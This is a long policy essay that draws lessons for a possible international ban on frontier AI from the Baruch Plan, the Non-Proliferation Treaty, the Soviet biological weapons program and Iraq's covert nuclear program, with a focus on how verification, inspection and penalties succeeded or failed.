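For AI, a rule of this kind would make it an offense to own a large unregistered cluster of chips, with no need to show what the chips were computing. It would be harder to apply than the uranium rule, because uranium had few commercial uses in 1946 and AI chips have many. An agreement would have to register an enormous lawful trade before an unregistered cluster could count as a warning.

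### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. It kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had said much less about punishment, expecting that other countries would respond to a warning sign "alone or in concert". In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also made clear that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls and punishments were in place.

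Acheson's committee had allowed for that delay before Baruch did. When it forwarded the consultants' report, it noted that the report did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any particular date. The Soviet Union instead wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards.

Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On December 31 the Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the plan, objecting that it did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviets did not want to lose their veto, and the Americans would not give up the bomb while their army was demobilizing and Soviet troops were in eastern Europe.

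Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Accepting the plan would have meant stopping that program and admitting foreign geologists, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unknown number of years and their experience permanently. The secrets needed for the opening negotiations would have been little compensation, since Acheson's committee thought they might save a capable country at most one year out of five in building a bomb.

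The order of the steps was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. An AI agreement would face the same problem if one country were clearly ahead, because a halt would leave that country with its models and trained staff, and the others would have to trust that it had stopped.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

The United States then tried to keep its nuclear knowledge to itself, but this did not work for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Sarkar found in the archives that France and India negotiated the first cooperation agreement on reactor technology in 1951, partly because both resented American secrecy (*From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*).

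President Eisenhower changed US policy in December 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States would share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Eisenhower also proposed an international agency that would hold a stock of nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful projects. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but most reactors and fuel went directly from one country to another, and the IAEA became mainly an inspector and technical adviser.

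The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this arrangement general. Its bargain is in five articles:

- **Article I:** states with nuclear weapons will not give them to anyone or help other states make them.
- **Article II:** all other members will not make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** those other members accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.
- **Article IV:** every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members will help each other to develop it.
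- **Article VI:** all members will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm.

The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. It bans weapons for all other members but allows them a very wide range of peaceful nuclear activity. The five got something like a license with weak conditions, since the duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI has no deadline and the inspections required by Article III do not apply to them. Any member may leave on three months' notice, as North Korea later announced it was doing.

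This was close to the arrangement that the consultants had rejected in 1946. A member may own a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, so finding one is no longer a warning sign. Inspectors must check whether the owner declared the plant and whether all the material in it is still there. Even then, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, a state may be able to hide other material or facilities. By October 2024, 155 states had signed agreements accepting the stronger inspections that the IAEA introduced in 1997, and 143 of those agreements were in force.

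The consultants had seen no prospect of security in such a system. That now looks too gloomy, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and far more could have built them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits this record to American promises to defend allies and tough penalties for states caught trying to build a bomb, as well as to inspection, but doubts that it will last.

### Whether civil programs led to bombs

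Legal nuclear aid could train the people who later break the rules. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this idea in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another civil nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Fuhrmann also traced the link in short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no civil nuclear aid is proliferation-proof.

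A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil help, so the agreements might simply reflect that ambition. The suppliers' motives count somewhat against this. Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* argues that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil on good terms, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. If so, the agreements depended partly on the suppliers' goals and are less likely to be just a sign that the recipient wanted a bomb.

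Nicholas Miller got a different answer in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which looked only at nuclear energy programs. He counted a country as having one if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Up to 2009, 28 countries had such a program and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had started their energy program first. Only one of those five, Argentina, already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

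| Miller's comparison | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence estimates that put the weapons program too low | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence estimates that put it too high | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons work that brought US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

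The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but the 0.51% comes from only about four countries starting weapons programs. If reactors under construction are not counted, the order reverses, to 0.17% for countries with a running reactor and 0.25% for the rest. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, and wealth and industry make a bomb easier to build whether or not a country has reactors.

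To separate these effects, Miller used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons program in a given year, x is 1 if it has an energy program and 0 if not, and e^b is the factor by which an energy program multiplies the odds. Miller then added other variables to the right-hand side. With wealth and industry included, an energy program multiplied the odds by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. The effect of energy programs was negative in seven of the model's nine versions, and none of the nine effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

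So few countries ever started weapons programs that these tests could easily miss a modest effect, and Miller concedes that their statistical power is limited. The success rates also depend on how North Korea is classified. If it counts as having had an energy program, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a reactor there, the rates become five of ten against two of seven. Still, the data make it hard to believe that nuclear power was a main cause of proliferation.

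### Exposure and dependence

Miller's explanation is that an energy program makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder, partly because a weapons program becomes easier to detect. A country with power reactors buys equipment abroad, has large buildings and known scientists for spies to watch, and usually has inspectors on site. Miller checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries. About half of the assessments underestimated the weapons program when the country had no energy program, compared with about a seventh when it had one.

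The assessments were not much more accurate, however. Only about a third were right in both groups, and energy programs mostly replaced misses with false alarms. Fewer misses make it easier to catch cheats, but a false alarm can push a neighbor into starting its own program. The sample may also be skewed, because governments choose what to declassify and may prefer to keep their worst misses secret.

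Nuclear energy programs also give the countries that supply them leverage, because suppliers can threaten to cut off fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. American officials saw the advantage of being a supplier as early as 1957. It proved useful in Taiwan, which started a weapons program and then, in the 1970s, started power reactors that ran on American fuel. At a 1977 meeting about American pressure over the nuclear program, most Taiwanese officials said they had to give way because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada, and both weapons programs ended in the late 1970s. Both places also relied on American protection, so fuel was only part of the reason. Japan's nuclear industry has also opposed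 a bomb, partly to protect its foreign trade.

This kind of pressure fails if suppliers do not use it. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all got the bomb while they had energy programs. The United States never sanctioned France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up the bomb, so they had little to gain by giving it up.

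### How both findings can hold

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They could gain training and contacts without becoming dependent on foreign fuel or having a large industry for spies to watch. In the inequality for covert programs, know-how raises W because it makes cheating cheaper and more likely to work. A power industry also raises W, but it raises p, the chance of being caught, and L, the loss that follows, as well. Know-how alone could therefore well encourage weapons programs even if a power industry has almost no net effect.

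Miller leaves out research reactors, but the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from one that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann also found more weapons programs among countries whose agreements specifically covered nuclear power, so the two studies do not fully agree. The most reasonable reading is that a legal channel is riskiest when it spreads skills without creating dependence.

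The legal channel certainly created insiders, in the sense of countries with the plants needed for a bomb. Miller cites a count of 21 countries that have had enrichment or plutonium-extraction facilities without getting nuclear weapons, 15 of which had energy programs. Miller considers this latency much less dangerous than arsenals, since a country without bombs cannot start a nuclear war. But latency is not harmless, because an unarmed state can still use its nuclear program to influence others. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways to do this: the state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to strike back later once it has one, or leave others in doubt about how far it has got.

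Licensed AI developers would resemble these latent states, but they might be harder to restrain. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier that stops deliveries can shut down a country's power stations fairly soon. An AI chip works for years after delivery, so a supplier can threaten only a licensee's future growth unless the chip needs regular permission to run. Even for reactors, the threat depends on suppliers acting together. By 2017, only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, and Russia had become the dominant exporter.

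## The Soviet biological weapons program under the 1972 ban

The consultants of 1946 could build their plan around uranium, and suppliers of reactor fuel later had some leverage over governments that wanted a bomb. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because making them takes much the same laboratories, equipment and training as making vaccines. The 1972 treaty banning them relies mostly on its members' word. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then, as a member, ran the largest biological weapons program in history. This is the hardest case for advocates of a frontier AI ban, because a superpower violated a ban and kept most of the program secret for well over a decade.

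### What the treaty forbids and allows

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons. The Soviet government interpreted the protocol as a promise not to use them first and went on developing them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

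Article I of the convention goes much further, banning members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in the text reprinted by the National Academies. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. But the exception for peaceful purposes is broad. A member may grow dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine or test a protective mask, and the treaty sets no numerical limit on the quantity. Whether a laboratory is lawful depends on what its owner intends, the same problem that led the 1946 consultants to give up on inspecting national nuclear plants.

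The convention has no inspectorate. Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections, and their negotiator considered the treaty a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross 2021). If they had insisted on inspections, there might therefore have been no ban.

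Members have other ways to check on each other, some legally binding and some voluntary, but UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) calls verification the "elusive" missing layer. Negotiators tried to add it after a special conference in September 1994 (Dando and Whitby, 2025), but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Verification was on the agenda again in August 2026. Negotiators then had only five days of meetings left to finish their report for a 2027 conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

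### The decision to expand

The Soviet program began in 1928, more than 40 years before the treaty. By the late 1960s it had stagnated, and some defense ministry officials saw no need for biological weapons when the country had so many nuclear ones. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American program. The United States then destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities to other work.

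At the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of their biological weapons program. The exact date is uncertain because the Russian files remain closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, relying mostly on interviews with scientists who worked in the program but were not senior enough to see such decisions made.

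Much of the pressure came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had for years suppressed genetics in favor of Trofim Lysenko's theories. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and reportedly said that the party would fund one weapon but not ten medicines. Several former colleagues told Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. He formed a strong alliance with General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and did have that interest. Ovchinnikov's campaign, like Homi Bhabha's for an Indian bomb, fits the domestic politics model.

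The military had its own reasons, since it tended to copy any new American technology and worried about war with the United States and with China. Zilinskas also lists the high probability that the program would stay secret as a cause. The absence of inspectors was therefore probably one of several reasons for the decision.

### Biopreparat and its cover stories

The new program needed an institution that could buy equipment and hire biologists without attracting attention. According to Zilinskas, a secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, which was civilian on paper but answered to the military. A large civilian industry already used methods similar to the program's to make drugs and food supplements, so a few more institutes did not look odd. In 1974 a second government order promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

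Biopreparat's institutes explained their work in three ways, depending on the listener's clearance, according to slides on Leitenberg's research from CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. They told outsiders that the work was civilian, and about 15% of it was. Staff with some clearance heard that the work was for defense against biological attack, a purpose the convention allows. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew about the weapons. At one institute, that was 30 of 4,200 employees. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

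Sources agree only roughly on how many sites the program had. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research and production facilities for the whole program, plus a test site. The CISSM slides list 45 for Biopreparat, not counting those of the defense and agriculture ministries. The total probably depends on how many supporting factories each source includes.

The staff figures differ more. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives 65,000 people for the whole program, a number it takes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history. *Biopreparat*, on the blog CounterVortex, repeats a lower count of about 30,000 at Biopreparat and 10,000 under the defense ministry. That count leaves out the agriculture and health ministries, which may explain part of the gap. By either count the program had tens of thousands of staff, though most were not weapons experts. The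 Federation of American Scientists estimates that Biopreparat had between 1,000 and 2,000 specialists in deadly pathogens.

### Sverdlovsk

The program's first serious leak was a release of anthrax that made people ill in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They reported 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105, according to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

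Reports of an explosion at a secret military site, with a thousand or more dead, reached Western newspapers by early 1980. American intelligence then rechecked its satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found possible support for the story, according to the National Security Archive. One intelligence committee concluded there was a high probability of an active weapons program at the site. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them, according to its *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified 1980 paper.

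The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were damaging the convention, or détente. The convention had no inspectorate, so there were no neutral inspectors to send.

Scientists settled the question only in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak and three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the city's southern edge, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat would not produce that pattern, and the study concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

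### Defectors and denials

Western governments did not understand the scale of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. (Leitenberg dates the defection to October and Zilinskas to March.) FAS reports that Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

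The CISSM slides count 18 years of successful cheating, apparently starting from the signing of the treaty. That is about right as the time until the cheating was proven, but suspicion was strong from 1980. Still, FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 history, describes Western intelligence on the program as meager in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. This was despite the program's tens of thousands of staff, which gave spies and potential defectors many chances to expose it. An AI program could be far smaller, so an AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have fewer potential ones.

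The Soviet Union also faced very few consequences for being caught. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the program quietly, and they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Senior officials raised the program as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. When Alibek delivered one official denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov replied that none of it was true.

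This means L was close to zero in the inequality for covert programs. In the first section's example, cutting L from 50 to 5 raises the share of cheats that inspectors have to catch from about 47% to 67%. The convention had no inspectors and no agreed punishment for violators caught by someone else.

One episode suggests that inspectors would have made a difference. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its stocks of biological weapons and the equipment for filling them. The CISSM slides attribute this discussion to separate talks on chemical weapons, which looked likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The ban had not led to any such discussion in 14 years. But the leaders planned to remove the evidence and keep the research, and the military delayed the removal until late 1989.

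### The trilateral inspections

After American pressure for a public admission, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. He ordered the program closed in April. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a system of visits, set out in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). At non-military sites, visitors could come at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. For military sites, the three governments promised only to set up working groups to arrange reciprocal visits.

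The first part worked, at least for a while. British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). The second part failed. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone could enter a military laboratory, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories, including some overseas. In an interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), David Franz, an American participant, recalled bargaining in October 1994 over how many laboratories each side could visit and what it could cover up.

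The process had ended by 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian obstruction and a president who had lost interest. Franz thinks the Western side made things worse by demanding confessions instead of working on a shared problem with more scientists involved. The two explanations are compatible, but Leitenberg's accounts for more, because the military officials who had run the program kept their jobs and had good reason to stall. The demand for reciprocity helped them do so. As Coe and Vaynman would expect, each side had sites it did not want the other to see, whether or not it was breaking the rules.

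The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. This produced more access than the agreement had, enough for them to be confident about what went on at those sites. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and returned to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

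### What the ban caused

The Soviet program was already 44 years old when the treaty opened for signature, so the ban did not create it. Whether the ban contributed to the program's expansion is harder to determine, because the American withdrawal, the treaty negotiations and the discovery of genetic engineering happened at nearly the same time. Ovchinnikov's argument relied on the new science, and he could have made it without any treaty.

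The ban may still have made cheating more attractive, because a weapon is worth more to a state when its rivals have given it up and stopped preparing for it. Zilinskas thinks part of the appeal was having weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against. In the inequality, other members' compliance raised W. The same could happen under an AI ban, where a single secret system would have no equally capable competitors.

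Soviet officials also doubted whether the United States had stopped. A Soviet delegation that visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972 complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet program that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. American agencies had encouraged this belief from late 1969 until mid-1971 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American program continued, apparently without informing the White House.

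Even the same researchers have given different accounts of how much this deception mattered. The 2012 history suggested that it may have led to a large expansion of one part of the Soviet program, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Politburo papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though papers written 15 years after a decision are weak evidence of why it was made. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over. Lower-ranking officials probably did doubt this, and their leaders probably found those doubts convenient. A government that honestly stops AI work under a ban should likewise not expect its rivals to believe it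 without proof.

Unlike the Soviet Union, the United States gave up its biological weapons, but this is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Nixon renounced them more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and Britain had already abandoned its own. American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and few governments are likely to think frontier AI has so little value.

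The convention had 189 members by March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Most have no known weapons program, though UN inspectors uncovered a large one in Iraq in the 1990s. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members probably never wanted the weapons. The lack of a known program is also weaker evidence than usual that a country has none, because nobody is inspecting.

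The ban's clearest effect was to make the Soviets hide their program among civilian institutes. Secrecy may also have made the program less useful. By 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older types of weapon, and the military had no means of delivering them to most of the United States. Leitenberg never found out what the weapons were for. So few people were cleared to discuss the program that perhaps nobody was in a position to question its purpose.

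### A ban on weapons with an open door for research

The convention's exception for peaceful and protective work is an unusually loose legal channel, in the sense used for AI. Members need no license, face no numerical limit, and no one inspects their facilities. The Soviet Union could therefore build most of a forbidden program openly and claim that each building was a vaccine plant or a defensive laboratory. The case is weaker evidence against bans in general than against a ban on the end product that leaves the work leading up to it unsupervised.

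An AI ban would have a similar gap if it outlawed superintelligence but let governments decide which of their large computing projects counted as peaceful. A compute threshold is better here because inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily an operator uses them without judging anyone's intentions. In 1992, the three governments agreed to a rougher version of this test, in which they would look for equipment or spare capacity that did not fit a laboratory's stated purpose. Inspectors could similarly compare a data center's computing capacity with the needs of its declared customers. A government with a large AI industry could still invent some of those customers, much as Biopreparat kept 15% of its work civilian.

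## Iraq's secret nuclear program inside the inspection system

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no regular inspections, but IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear scientists about twice a year. Iraq joined the NPT at the end of the 1960s, bought its reactors openly, and accepted safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It still ran a large secret weapons program for about ten years, partly at the site the inspectors visited.

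### The Osirak reactor

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor, known as Osirak, which was much worse at making plutonium. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly described the purchase as a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

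The terms of the sale were strict. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, they included regular IAEA inspections, cameras around the reactor core, seals on the fuel rods and French managers until 1989. France also promised to withhold new fuel if it saw signs of misuse.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made varied widely. The table uses the figures Reiter collected. Its last column assumes a bomb with 5 kg of plutonium, a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

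| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to get 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

All of these figures assume that nobody stopped the work. To make enough for one bomb, operators would have had to move uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians present every day. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could keep inspectors away or black out the cameras. Iraq did shut inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, but some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Secret production would also have used extra fuel, which Iraq could get only from France. Reiter therefore seems right that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb.

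### What the Israeli strike did

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started up. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) reports that the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Governments condemned it at first, but many officials later saw it as a success. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak thought it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years, and Bill Clinton called it "a really good thing" in retrospect.

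Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with the scientists, and reached a different conclusion. She found that before the strike the program had little political direction and no large facilities hidden from inspectors. Its best-known physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under arrest. In her account, the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how, which it could later have used in a reactor without safeguards. Matthew Fuhrmann saw the same danger in civil nuclear aid.

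Saddam brought Jafar back in September 1981 and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, also give 7,000 scientists, plus 20,000 workers, and put the total value for 1981 to 1991 at $5–10 billion. Reiter's $10 billion is therefore probably the high end of a decade's spending rather than an annual budget.

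The best defense of the strike is Jeremy Tamsett's, which Reiter summarizes and disputes. Tamsett credits the strike for Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991. He argues that it pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where Iraq ran into supply and engineering problems that it could not solve in time. Reiter replies that inspectors and the French would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq also had not finished designing the explosive parts of a bomb by 1991, which it would have needed with either material.

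The claim that Iraq had no weapons program before 1981 needs qualifying. Saddam told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq had to have nuclear weapons, and Iraqi scientists were already looking at enrichment. The scientists who later blamed the Israeli strike had reason to present their program as a reaction to it. But Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the strike, and the money came afterwards. The strike probably turned a vague ambition into a well-funded secret program years earlier than would have happened under inspections alone, while closing off a plutonium route that was unlikely to work.

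The bombing also rid Iraq of its French monitors. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would look like an admission and that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors from inside. The IAEA could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and outsiders could conclude that the danger had passed. But a classified State Department assessment predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The same argument returned with the strikes on Iran in 2025. For AI, the risk is that the owner of a declared data center would respond to an attack by hiding the next one.

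### The buildings next door

Osirak stood at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, near Baghdad. After the strike, IAEA inspectors kept visiting two smaller reactors there, a fuel laboratory and a storage building. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 war, was surprised to find a whole development area that safeguards inspectors had never entered. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there, Perricos says in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002).

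The inspectors missed the secret program because their job was to compare Iraq's declared nuclear material with its records, and a building with no declared material had no records to check. NTI's *IAEA Safeguards* points out that the agency already had the right to make sure that a state had declared everything it should. In practice, it kept to declared material because governments expected treaty members to keep their word, and few wanted the agency to look for false declarations. Detection was also harder because inspectors had to give at least 24 hours' notice of ordinary visits, and a week's notice of some, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

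Few people were looking for Iraq's main enrichment method, either. In electromagnetic isotope separation, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply and lands in its own collector. The United States enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned the method and declassified much of it. Iraq chose it because the open literature explained it well and export controls did not cover the main equipment, according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). The first inspectors to arrive after the war were looking for centrifuges. The consultants of 1946 had worried about a factory that used an unknown principle, but Iraq escaped notice with a well-known one that everybody considered obsolete. An AI inspectorate that watched only for the newest chips could likewise miss a program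 that used older ones.

### The plan to divert the reactor fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. But it had 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in the fuel for its research reactors, all of it declared and under safeguards. In mid-August, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract this uranium and build a bomb within six months. The IAEA later estimated that they could have recovered about 25 kg, according to NTI. Albright assumes that an Iraqi bomb would have needed 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

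Iraq planned to begin diverting the fuel after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The bomb was due by the end of February 1991. Visits were about six months apart, so inspectors would have found the fuel missing around May, about three months after the bomb was due.

The bomb was behind schedule. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished one between the middle and the end of 1991 if it solved its remaining technical problems, so an inspection in May might still have given some warning. The extraction plant was ready for use just before allied bombing began on January 17 and destroyed it. By then, workers had cut the ends off a single fuel element. The IAEA eventually accounted for all the fuel and removed it from Iraq.

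Iraq had held the fuel lawfully. Inspectors could confirm that it was there on the day of a visit, but Iraq could divert it between visits. A licensed AI developer would have the same opportunity if its auditors came twice a year and it could finish a forbidden training run in four months. Continuous monitoring would remove the delay in detecting the run, but regulators would still need time to respond.

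### What inspectors found after the war

The UN Security Council's cease-fire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors access to any place, person or document. Iraq responded by hiding what it could. At Tuwaitha, the first team found that someone had further damaged some buildings after the bombing and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs and helped identify the site as an enrichment plant.

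The second inspection team found proof in June. While guards held the team up at the gate of a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. In July, Thorne writes, Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It denied any work on the weapon itself until October. By then, inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad and spent days confined to a parking lot because they refused to return them.

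Even with these powers, the inspectors did not learn of the 1990 diversion plan until August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents it had hidden.

Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb still differ. Davis and Kay estimated in 1992 that it had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Albright, who had access to later documents, thought Iraq would have had enough home-produced uranium for its first bomb by 1995.

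Iraq hid its biological weapons program in a similar way. It denied having any offensive program until July 1995 and, after Kamel's defection, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Two years later, UNSCOM, the UN commission searching for these weapons, still had outside experts examining Iraq's supposedly full and final disclosure (UNSCOM, 1997).

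### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state signs in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state has to describe every building on its nuclear sites and all its work related to nuclear fuel, including work that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit those buildings at short notice and take samples that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. They can also compare the state's account with satellite images, trade records and other governments' intelligence. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks these powers would have let the agency prevent most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

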